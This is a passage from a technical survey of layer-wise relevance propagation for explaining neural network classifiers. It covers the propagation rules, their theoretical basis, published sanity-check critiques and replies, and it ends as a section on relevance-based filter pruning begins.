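| Squared weights | (3, −4) | (1.88, 1.16) | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| Bounded pixels, range 0 to 4 | (2, −3) | (1.89, 1.17) | 0.33 and 0.67 |

The shares add up to 1 in every row. The squared-weights rule divides relevance in proportion to $w_{ij}^2$. It uses the nearest root point and suits inputs that can take any value.

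### The γ rule and the rule for pixels

The γ rule came later, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview*, which Montavon, Binder and colleagues published in 2019. It strengthens positive weights without discarding negative ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)} R_j$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The γ rule is the same as the basic rule when γ = 0, and it approaches the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 as γ grows. A programming tutorial from TU Berlin combines the basic, ε and γ rules into one formula, where the user supplies a function that modifies the weights and a constant for the denominator.

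Pixels need their own rule because, depending on how the software codes them, they can be negative. Let $l_i$ and $h_i$ be the lowest and highest values that pixel $i$ can take, with $l_i \le 0 \le h_i$, and let $w^-$ be the negative part of a weight. Montavon and colleagues derive

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k \left( x_k w_{kj} - l_k w_{kj}^+ - h_k w_{kj}^- \right)} R_j$$

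The numerator measures how much higher the unit's sum is than it would be if the pixel had its least favourable value. In the table, the second input gets two thirds of the relevance despite its negative weight, because its value is 1 and could have been 4. For the same reason, a black pixel coded as zero can receive relevance, while the basic rule and gradient times input always give it none.

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on pairs of handwritten digits. A network with 400 hidden units had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Sensitivity analysis put much of its score on the image's empty border. A Taylor expansion of the whole network at a nearby root point lost a large part of the relevance. The pixel rule conserved all the relevance and covered the digit completely, though with some blur.

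Montavon and colleagues then explained two large ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, using the pixel rule in the first layer and α = 1, β = 0 everywhere else. The heatmaps of the two networks looked alike. With the older LRP rules, the best parameters depended on the network. For example, α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave heatmaps that were too sparse on GoogleNet. However, the older rules gave sharper heatmaps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the picture. They could not explain why and left the question to future work.

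They wanted heatmaps to be conservative and free of negative scores. They admit that these two properties barely constrain the heatmap, since giving every pixel an equal share of the output satisfies both, as does giving all of it to the first pixel. Ruling out negative scores also assumes that nothing in the picture counts against the class.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation for one unit is valid as long as relevance equals activation. This is no longer true in lower layers, so deep Taylor decomposition assumes that $R_j = a_j c_j$, where $c_j$ is positive and constant. The constant multiplies every share equally, so the same rule applies in the next layer down.

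The factor is not really constant. Under the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, and writing $k$ for the units above, it is

$$c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+} R_k$$

The activation $a_j$ appears in the denominator and also affects $R_k$. Samek and colleagues reply that nested sums dilute this dependence. Their argument is plausible when many units contribute. Doubling one of a hundred equal contributions raises the sum by 1%, but doubling a contribution that makes up half the sum raises it by 50%.

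Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, also examine the root points. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies on the same linear piece as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region where the root points may lie, and point out that the propagation rules do not ensure that the root points stay inside it.

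To check how often the rules break this condition, they built a random, untrained network with three layers of ten units and computed root points for 1,000 inputs. They compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input, which must be equal if the two points lie on the same piece. For the γ rule with γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.7% of the root points. The network's output at 13.85% of the root points was exactly the same as at the original input, so the difference between the two points can't explain the output. A small, untrained network is enough to refute a general claim, but it gives no estimate of the error in a trained classifier.

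Sixt and Landgraf also prove that if the root points do not move when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point. If the root points may move, how they move affects the relevance in the next layer down, and someone free to choose their movement could obtain any heatmap. They conclude that the theory can't justify a particular explanation because it permits every explanation.

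Their criticism applies to the claim, made in several reviews, that the theory makes LRP trustworthy. The heatmaps may still be right, because a rule can work well without a valid derivation. Deep Taylor decomposition remains useful for designing rules because it shows which comparison a rule makes at each unit and whether the comparison point is a possible input, but only experiments can provide evidence that a rule describes a network correctly.

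### Different rules for different layers

By 2019, LRP's developers recommended different rules for different layers instead of one rule for the whole network. For an image classifier such as VGG-16, the 2019 overview uses the basic rule near the output, the ε rule in the middle, the γ rule in the lower layers and the pixel rule at the input.

Units near the output often serve several classes at once, and the heatmap should show what distinguishes the chosen class from the others. The basic rule keeps both positive and negative contributions and stays close to the function. It becomes noisy when applied through many layers because the gradients of deep networks vary erratically, so Samek and colleagues reserve it for simple functions such as the topmost layers.

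The ε rule removes part of this noise. Samek and colleagues found that it worked well in fully connected layers and in the top convolutional layers. However, a larger ε may remove weak but real evidence along with the noise.

In the lower layers, it is hard to say whether a single pixel helped or hindered the prediction. The γ rule and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 favour positive contributions and spread relevance over groups of neighbouring pixels. This makes the heatmaps smoother and easier to read, but removes most of the evidence against the class. If every layer uses α = 1 and β = 0, the heatmaps for two different classes may also look almost the same, a weakness that later randomisation tests exposed.

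Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutional layers makes the heatmap depend on the class again. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the improvement is limited because the convolutional layers still produce a nearly fixed pattern, and the upper layers only strengthen or weaken parts of it. If the last convolutional layer has a grid of 8 by 8 positions, the class can affect the heatmap only at that resolution.

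Other networks need other combinations. Samek and colleagues explained a model that answers questions about pictures of geometric objects. For the pictures they used α = 1 and β = 0 in all layers, which had done better in measurements than a combination of rules, and for the text they used the ε rule. They also recommend trying α = 1, β = 0 first on an unfamiliar ReLU network, because it has no parameter to tune. They note that it works well for pruning, even though its heatmaps of ordinary image classifiers are not selective enough.

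The text part of that model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence word by word and multiplies signals by "gates" between 0 and 1 that control how much passes through. There is no obvious way to divide the relevance of a product between gate and signal, so researchers have tried splitting it equally, splitting it in proportion to their values, and giving all of it to the signal. The last method clearly did best on standard LSTMs. Samek and colleagues justify it with a root point where the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged.

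Choosing a rule for each kind of layer makes LRP adaptable but harder to test. The 2019 overview advises users to ask which kind of explanation a person finds most understandable, which may lead them to choose a clear heatmap over an accurate one. Samek and colleagues suggest tuning the rules against an objective measure where one exists. Pruning provides such a measure, because one can remove the units with the lowest scores and see how much accuracy falls.

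### Equal functions, unequal relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation can produce different relevance scores for two networks that give the same output for every input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires an attribution method to give such networks the same scores, a property it calls implementation invariance. Gradient times input has this property because the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. In ReLU networks, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, so it has the property too.

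The other rules do not. The larger of two positive inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, can be computed in several ways, including these:

$$f_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \max(0, x_1 + x_2)\right]$$

$$f_B = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2)$$

For the input (3, 1), both networks output 3. With α = 1 and β = 0, network A assigns 2.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$, while network B assigns them 2 and 1. A max-pooling layer also computes the larger value, and the usual convention assigns all relevance to the larger input, so the scores are 3 and 0.

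This is a serious defect for someone who wants to know what a function depends on, because the heatmap partly reflects how an engineer implemented the function. It matters less for pruning, because a filter exists only in a particular network and its score has to depend on how that network computes the function.

### Merging batch normalisation

Some differences between equivalent networks are accidental, and canonisation removes them by rewriting the network in a standard form before applying LRP. The most common case is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's values to make training more stable. After training, it subtracts a stored mean μ, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale $g$ and adds a learned shift $t$. All of these are fixed numbers, so one can merge them into the weights and bias of the preceding layer:

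$$w'_{ij} = \frac{g_j}{\sigma_j} w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = \frac{g_j}{\sigma_j}(b_j - \mu_j) + t_j$$

The merged network gives the same outputs, and LRP no longer needs a rule for a separate normalisation layer. A simpler option is to pass relevance back through the normalisation layer unchanged. Montavon and colleagues did this in 2015 for the normalisation layers of CaffeNet and GoogleNet, although those were not batch normalisation layers.

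Skipping batch normalisation when propagating relevance can assign it to the wrong input. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a sum of 4, and the normalisation has a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 1, a scale of −1 and no shift. The output is −(4 − 6) = 2. If one skips the normalisation and uses α = 1 and β = 0, all relevance goes to the first input. Merging the normalisation into the preceding layer changes the contributions to −6 and 2, with a bias of 6. The same rule then gives all relevance to the second input, provided it leaves the bias out of the denominator. The merged version has the correct direction, because the first input lowered the output and the second raised it.

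The order of layers also affects how normalisation is merged. In the picture-question model, normalisation came after the ReLU, so it has to be merged into the following layer. This merge is exact because the model's convolutions do not pad the edges of the picture. If a convolution padded them with zeros, the merged bias would be slightly wrong at the edges. Canonisation also can't make LRP implementation-invariant in general, since it would not turn network A into network B.

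### When relevance changes smoothly

The rules that lack implementation invariance have an advantage over the gradient. A ReLU network's output changes gradually as its input does, but its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows this. Gradient times input gives scores of 2.01 and 0 at (2.01, 2), and 0 and 2.01 at (2, 2.01). With α = 1 and β = 0, network A has scores of 1.01 and 1.00 at the first point, and 1.00 and 1.01 at the second.

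The reason lies in how much relevance a unit passes on when it has only just become active. Let $P$ be the sum of its positive contributions and $N$ the size of its negative ones, with no bias. In ordinary backpropagation, an active unit multiplies the signal by 1 and an inactive one by 0. LRP replaces this switch with the unit's activation divided by the denominator of the rule. For an active unit the factors are:

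| Rule | Factor | Value at $P = 1.01$, $N = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1 | 1 |
| ε rule, ε = 0.1 | $(P - N)/(P - N + \varepsilon)$ | 0.09 |
| γ rule, γ = 0.25 | $(P - N)/((1 + \gamma)P - N)$ | 0.04 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | $(P - N)/P$ | 0.01 |

Under every rule except the basic one, the factor rises gradually from zero as the unit switches on. If ε or γ is very small, the rise is so steep that it is almost a jump.

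Several conditions must hold to keep the scores from jumping. The user has to keep explaining the same class, because the scores can jump if the software always explains the predicted class and the prediction changes. They can also jump if max-pooling layers, which VGG-16 contains, pass all relevance to the largest input. Positive biases need a share of the relevance, because otherwise a unit that is active only because of its bias passes everything to whichever input makes the first tiny contribution. A β above zero causes a similar problem. With α = 2 and β = 1, a unit with relevance 1 gives −1 to its only negative contributor even if the contribution is just −0.001, and nothing once the contribution reaches zero.

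Deep Taylor decomposition doesn't guarantee continuity either. Sixt and Landgraf point out that its root point can jump from one linear piece to the next, so the smoothness comes from particular rules rather than the theory behind them. Scores can also be smooth but wrong, as when the output is divided equally among all pixels. Still, continuity gives similar inputs similar scores, which should make an average over reference samples less erratic.

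### Removing the small denominators

A later proposal changes the denominator altogether. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame noisy heatmaps on division by sums close to zero. Their rule divides by the number of inputs $M_j$ instead:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{M_j}\, a_i w_{ij} R_j$$

A further factor adjusts for layer size. No parameter needs tuning, and a small sum at a unit can no longer produce enormous messages. The exception is networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it back in. For these networks, Nyiri and Gibaru have to rescale the two branches before adding them, which again means dividing by sums that could be small.

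They describe conservation as holding up to a common factor, which is much weaker than the original requirement. The messages from a unit without a bias add up to $z_j R_j / M_j$, so units with large sums pass on a larger multiple of their relevance. In the two-input network from the earlier section, the hidden units keep their scores of 3 and −1, but the inputs get 0.5 and 3.5, compared with −1 and 3 under the basic rule. The total doubles from 2 to 4, and the first input's score changes sign.

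Nyiri and Gibaru tested the new rule by keeping only the highest-scoring inputs of each picture, setting the rest to zero and measuring accuracy. On a classifier of cats and dogs, keeping 15% of the inputs gave an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the next best LRP rule. On ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier with skip connections, the ε rule produced numbers too large for the computer to represent unless ε was above 1. These results suggest that the new rule finds inputs sufficient for the prediction. But the competing methods each used a single rule throughout the network, so whether the new rule would beat a good combination of rules remains unclear.

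### Testing the heatmaps on photographs

Samek, Binder and colleagues extended pixel flipping to photographs in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (2017). They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, an earlier method that projects activations back to the pixels. The test used 5,040 pictures each from ImageNet and two sets of scene photographs.

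They divided each picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by their total score in the heatmap. They replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, about 16% of the picture, with random colours one at a time, in order, and recorded how far the class score fell. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. A better ranking should make the score fall sooner, so they averaged the fall over all the steps. LRP's rankings produced the largest average fall on all three collections.

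The experiment is much stronger evidence than the 2015 test on digits, because it covers realistic networks and compares LRP with other methods. But random colours create pictures unlike any in the network's training data, which may cause part of the fall. The test also checks only the order of the regions, not the size or sign of their scores. It doesn't compare LRP with gradient times input, so it can't show how much the newer propagation rules add to that method.

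Heatmaps have also exposed classifiers that are right for the wrong reason. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues named such models after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Their *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019) examined an advanced bag-of-words classifier, not a deep network. The classifier was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs in 20 classes.

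Looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, so the researchers grouped them automatically. They computed an LRP heatmap for each picture of a horse, shrank the heatmaps to a common size and applied spectral clustering, which groups items by similarity. A person then only had to inspect examples from each group. The groups revealed several strategies. Some heatmaps marked a horse and rider, others the hurdles of a jumping course, and others a line of text at the bottom of the picture naming its source.

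About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this source tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one of them, the classifier no longer labelled it a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's output changed from car to horse. These edits are the strongest part of the study because they confirm the finding without relying on LRP. Measuring ordinary test accuracy could not have revealed the problem, because the test pictures carried the same tags.

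The tag was easy to find because it was always in roughly the same place and people could recognise it at a glance. Samek and colleagues note that researchers had already reported the tag in 2016, so the 2019 study shows that grouping can recover a known fault with less manual work. The study doesn't measure how many faults the method misses. For instance, a classifier that relied on a slight colour cast over the whole picture might produce heatmaps with nothing noticeably unusual in them.

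## 2017 to 2025: tests that attribution methods failed, and the replies

Heatmaps can expose a fault in a classifier only if they depend on what the classifier has learned. From 2017 on, researchers tested this by changing a network or its input in ways that had a known effect on the output, then checking whether the heatmap changed to match. Some of these tests left out LRP and others covered only one of its rules, which matters because the rules behave very differently.

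### Shifting every pixel by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The two networks have the same weights, and only the biases of the first layer differ. If $m_i$ is the shift of pixel $i$, the new bias is $b_j - \sum_i w_{ij} m_i$, and the sum in each first-layer unit is

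$$\sum_i w_{ij}(x_i + m_i) + b_j - \sum_i w_{ij} m_i = \sum_i w_{ij} x_i + b_j$$

All activations are therefore the same as before, and both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the heatmaps should also be the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

The plain gradient meets this requirement because it depends only on the weights and on which units are active. Gradient times input does not, and neither does LRP under the basic rule, the only LRP rule tested. For example, suppose a unit has weights 2 and 1, no bias, and inputs 0 and 1. Its sum is 1, and if its relevance is also 1, the basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 0 and 1. After the shift, the inputs are −1 and 0, and a bias of 3 keeps the sum at 1. The inputs now get relevances of −2 and 0, and the bias gets the remaining 3.

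The shift need not be the same for every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues computed a faint pattern that would make gradient times input show a cat, limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible, and added it to every picture. They adjusted the biases so that the network's outputs did not change, but the basic-rule heatmap of a digit now showed a cat. Integrated gradients with a black baseline had passed the uniform-shift test but failed this one too. Averaging heatmaps over noisy copies of the picture (SmoothGrad) did not help. Among the attribution methods, only PatternAttribution, which estimates its root points from the covariance of the data, passed every version of the test.

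Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data before computing a heatmap, which cancels a constant shift, but they add that it won't cancel every transformation. The pixel rule from deep Taylor decomposition fixes the problem more directly for LRP. If the user shifts the bounds $l_i$ and $h_i$ along with the pixel, the shift drops out of the numerator, because $w_{ij} = w_{ij}^+ + w_{ij}^-$. In the example, the pixel rule gives the inputs relevances of 0 and 1 both before and after the shift. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid the basic rule in the first layer, but it does not count against LRP in general.

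### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. They also randomised single layers. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training data, which they could do only by memorising it. A heatmap that stays the same in these tests can't help anyone find out what the model has learned.

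They ran the tests on Inception V3 and on smaller networks for digits and pictures of clothing. They measured similarity by rank correlation between the pixel scores and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. The gradient's heatmaps changed substantially, but those of guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) reported in *When Explanations Lie* that a programming error had exaggerated this result for the early layers, but their own run confirmed that guided backpropagation ignores changes to the last layer.

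Adebayo and colleagues tested LRP only indirectly, through gradient times input, which the ε rule approximates in ReLU networks. The result depended on how they compared the heatmaps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline comes from the input, which appears in the product whatever the gradient is. Replacing the gradient with random numbers also left the structure of the input visible, especially in mostly empty pictures.

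This is more a warning about looking at heatmaps than a failure of the scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods which leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to randomised weights. It counts DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value at a baseline, as one of these methods. The basic LRP rule belongs to this group in ReLU networks, but the rules that LRP's developers recommend for most layers do not.

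The test's result also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. A network trained to classify the digit and one trained to classify the shape gave visibly different heatmaps, and both differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. In a photograph with one prominent object, almost any method will highlight that object, so the heatmap can't change much.

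### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues tested LRP itself under several rules and found a mathematical reason for the failures. Under the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, passing relevance down through a layer means multiplying it by a matrix. Each column lists the shares of one upper unit's relevance that go to the units below. These shares are never negative and add up to 1. They depend on the activations, so for a given picture the matrices are the same whichever class one explains.

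Suppose a network has two classes, two units in every layer, and these three matrices, with $Z_3$ nearest the output:

$$Z_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Z_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Z_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Explaining the class "cat" starts with relevance (1, 0) and explaining "dog" with (0, 1), so the two columns of the product are the two heatmaps:

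$$Z_2 Z_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.40 \\ 0.40 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z_1 Z_2 Z_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.58 & 0.52 \\ 0.42 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the top layer, the first unit has 0.6 of the relevance for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". This gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2 one layer down and to 0.06 at the input. Each multiplication replaces the two patterns with weighted averages of the next matrix's columns, and two such averages can't be further apart than the columns are.

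If this continues, all columns end up pointing in the same direction. Such a matrix has rank one, and any relevance fed into it produces the same pattern at a different strength. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one, provided the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations with random positive matrices the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, seven multiplications were enough to make the columns indistinguishable at the computer's numerical precision. Convolutions slow the convergence because each position passes relevance only to its neighbourhood.

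Negative shares can prevent the convergence. The columns (3, −2) and (−1, 2) also each add up to 1, but their first entries differ by 4, so multiplying by this matrix quadruples the gap. The basic rule produces such matrices, and its heatmaps don't converge.

Sixt and colleagues checked the theory on 200 pictures per network. On VGG-16, the α = 1, β = 0 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. When they compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a randomly chosen one, the structural similarity (SSIM) was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They also started the backward pass from random relevance and measured how closely the results aligned, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. All the modified forms of backpropagation they tested reached at least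 0.99, except the basic rule, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, LRP with α = 5 and β = 4. The popular setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, although it allows negative shares and so falls outside the theorem. Raising the parameters to 5 and 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the heatmaps noisy.

Combining rules helps only in part. Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers lets the class affect the heatmap, but only coarsely. The combination did not solve the problem in ResNet50, which has just one fully connected layer, preceded by an averaging step that gives every position of the last grid the same gradient. The theorem does not cover the γ rule, which keeps some negative shares. With a large γ, however, this rule comes close to α = 1, β = 0, so the same weakness would probably return gradually as γ increases.

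Another remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the one for the chosen class. In the example this leaves 0.06 and −0.06, which correctly shows that the first input favours "cat", but the difference is only about a tenth of the original scores. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not restore the information lost in the backward pass. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains the insensitivity without assuming non-negative matrices, so its theory also covers guided backpropagation.

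### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues, most of whom had helped to develop LRP, found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that two kinds of test ranked the methods in nearly opposite order. In the first, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded how far the class score fell in three networks. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The gradient methods did better in the second, the randomisation test.

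They blame part of this on the similarity measure. One factor of the SSIM for two patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the scores are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM, which the test counts as a perfect result. Rank correlation has the same flaw. A method can therefore do better simply by being noisy, and gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy.

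They also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, so its relevance should be low both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, randomising one convolutional layer changed the logits only moderately, because most of the signal bypassed that layer.

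Strong activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Suppose a unit receives equal numbers of large and small activations, and every large one is at least ten times as large as every small one. If the weights are random with mean zero and the large activations together contribute a positive amount, the small ones together contribute more than the large ones with probability at most about 3%. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, this limit rises to about 9%. A faithful heatmap of the randomised network should therefore still resemble the original to some extent.

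These arguments are convincing but limited, and Binder and colleagues state the limits. They accept that randomising the weights should change the heatmap. They would keep the test as a yes-or-no check, but not use the amount of change to rank methods that pass. They also admit that blurring parts of a picture makes it unnatural, and that the result depends on how the picture is altered.

Their reply does not address the proof about positive-only rules. Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmaps of two classes without randomising the network. The positive-only rules gave nearly identical heatmaps, even though the network's evidence for the two classes differed. Noise may explain why gradient methods gave less similar heatmaps, but it does not explain this result. Shared activations should make the heatmaps somewhat similar, but hardly this similar. The positive-only rules also do poorly on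 the yes-or-no check on VGG-16, which has no skip connections, because their heatmaps stayed almost the same even after randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. The constant-shift objection to the basic rule also stands, because it does not involve random weights.

### Changing the heatmap but not the answer

The cat in the digit required an altered network, but in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed only the input image. With changes too small to see, they could make the heatmap resemble almost any target while the network's output stayed nearly constant. This worked on LRP as well as on gradient methods. The paper proposes replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the explanation, which makes the heatmap harder to manipulate.

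### Tests with known answers

Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) built the CLEVR-XAI benchmark to provide a correct heatmap to compare against, which none of the tests described so far does. It consists of computer-generated scenes of geometric objects and questions about them, such as what colour a particular object is. The program that generates a scene records where each object is, so researchers can measure how much of the relevance falls on the objects the question is about. This assumes that a network that answers correctly has used those objects, which is likely but not certain.

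The picture-question model from the previous section performs a task of this kind. Using α = 1 and β = 0 in all its image layers scored better in measurements than a combination of rules. This is compatible with the proof of class insensitivity because the question is an input to the network, so changing it changes the activations and the shares that make up the matrices. The relevance a rule assigns can therefore change with the question even if it does not depend on the class being explained.

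The grid pointing game tests more directly whether a heatmap depends on the class. It places photographs of different classes in one grid and measures what share of the positive relevance for a class falls on the photograph that shows it. With four photographs, an evenly spread heatmap would score 25%. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) used this game and other measures to study networks in which they trained only a final classification layer and kept the other layers frozen.

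The final layer made a surprisingly large difference. Since softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, one can add the same vector $\Delta$ to the weights of every class:

$$z_c' = \sum_i a_i (w_{ic} + \Delta_i) = z_c + \sum_i a_i \Delta_i$$

The last sum is the same for all classes, so it leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but it changes the relevance because LRP starts from the logit. Gairola and colleagues built two final layers that differed only in this way and explained the same class with LRP. One scored 65.7% in the grid game and the other scored 11.9%.

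For example, suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 4 and weights of 0.5 and −0.5 to two classes. It contributes 2 to one logit and −2 to the other. After adding 1 to both weights, it contributes 6 and 2, so it appears to support both classes, although the probabilities are unchanged. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss can't correct this, because under plain gradient descent the updates to the unit's weights sum to zero across classes. The average of those weights therefore keeps its random initial value unless another term in the loss shrinks it.

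Gairola and colleagues recommend binary cross-entropy instead. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, so it penalises a shift that raises the logits of wrong classes. They report that attributions from models trained with this loss consistently placed more relevance on the right object and scored better in pixel-deletion tests. This held for LRP and many other methods, for convolutional networks and transformers, and for several ways of training the frozen layers. The choice of loss for the final layer, which held less than 10% of the parameters, affected the results more than how the rest of the network had been trained.

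For an existing classifier, one can explain the difference between two logits. In the example, the unit contributes 4 to this difference both before and after the change. The objection also needs qualifying, because the two final layers give the same probabilities but different logits, and LRP decomposes the logit. The mistake is to read a share of the logit as evidence for one class over the others.

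### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether attribution scores can predict how a model would behave if its input were slightly different. A user might want to know whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the predicted chance of default. They prove that for a large group of methods, including integrated gradients, no procedure based on the attribution scores alone can reliably do better than random guessing. Many pairs of models have the same attribution scores at a given input but behave in opposite ways around it. The methods also failed in tests on eight datasets.

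The theorem assumes that the method satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over a baseline. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. The theorem also assumes that, for any behaviour near an input, the class of models includes ones that share that behaviour but differ in many ways further away. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition.

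LRP as people use it does not meet these premises. It conserves $f(x)$ rather than a difference from a baseline, and the basic rule does not conserve even that when there are biases. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 also violates linearity. For $f = 5x_1 - 3x_2$ at (1, 1), it gives the first input the whole output of 2, but for $5x_1$ alone it would give that input 5. Both premises hold in one case, when the basic rule is applied to a ReLU network without biases and the baseline is zero. But the scores are then gradient times input, so dividing a score by any nonzero input gives the slope, and the theorem's conclusion can't apply. Networks without biases are evidently too restricted a class for the theorem.

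The theorem doesn't cover LRP, but LRP can still predict such changes badly. In the two-input network used earlier to compare rules, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gave $x_1$ positive relevance, although a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the output. It gave $h_2$ zero relevance, although removing $h_2$ changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues warn against inferring a positive effect from a positive score or no effect from a zero score. They advise defining the question first and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it.

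### Which failures reach the hidden units

The constant shift does not affect the ranking of filters. It leaves every activation in the first hidden layer unchanged, and LRP computes the relevance of hidden units from those activations and the weights above them. The shift distorts only the last step, which assigns relevance to the pixels, although it would also affect a criterion that scored individual first-layer weights. The outline of the input that appears in heatmaps of randomised networks is likewise a problem for people interpreting the heatmaps. For a hidden unit, the factor corresponding to the input is its activation, which belongs in the score for the same reason as in the Taylor criterion.

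Convergence to rank one also affects the relevance scores of hidden units, and the effect gets stronger towards the input. Filters near the output are only a few multiplications away from the chosen logit, so their scores depend on it more than those of early filters, which barely do. Early filters' scores still depend on the image, because the activations determine how relevance is divided. Someone pruning a network for two of its ten classes can therefore get a suitable ranking by choosing reference samples from those two classes. However, positive-only rules can't show whether an early filter helps to tell the two classes apart. They also miss units that work by keeping the logits of wrong classes low, and deleting such units could cause errors.

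The shared part of the final weights may be more harmful for pruning. Deleting a hidden unit that adds 5 to every logit would not change the probabilities, but LRP would give that unit a high score. The backward pass would then give the units that feed it scores that are too high as well. To avoid this without changing the classifier's predictions, one can start from a difference between logits or subtract the average over classes from the final weights before computing relevance.

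Manipulated pictures are mainly a danger when a person relies on a heatmap that someone else has an interest in changing, as in an audit. A developer who ranks filters using their own photographs has no such opponent. But if tiny changes to a picture can alter its scores so much, a ranking based on a handful of pictures may be unreliable, which is one reason to average over more.

In both uses, a score can differ from the effect of a change. In pruning, researchers can measure this difference directly by removing the filters, and they later checked selected neurons in language models in much the same way.

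## 2019 to 2021: removing the least relevant filters

Yeom and colleagues proposed using relevance as a pruning criterion in a December 2019 preprint, which they last revised in March 2021. Several of them, including Binder, Müller and Samek, had helped to develop LRP. They reasoned that if LRP divides an output among the units that produced it, removing the units with the smallest shares should harm the network least.

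### The algorithm

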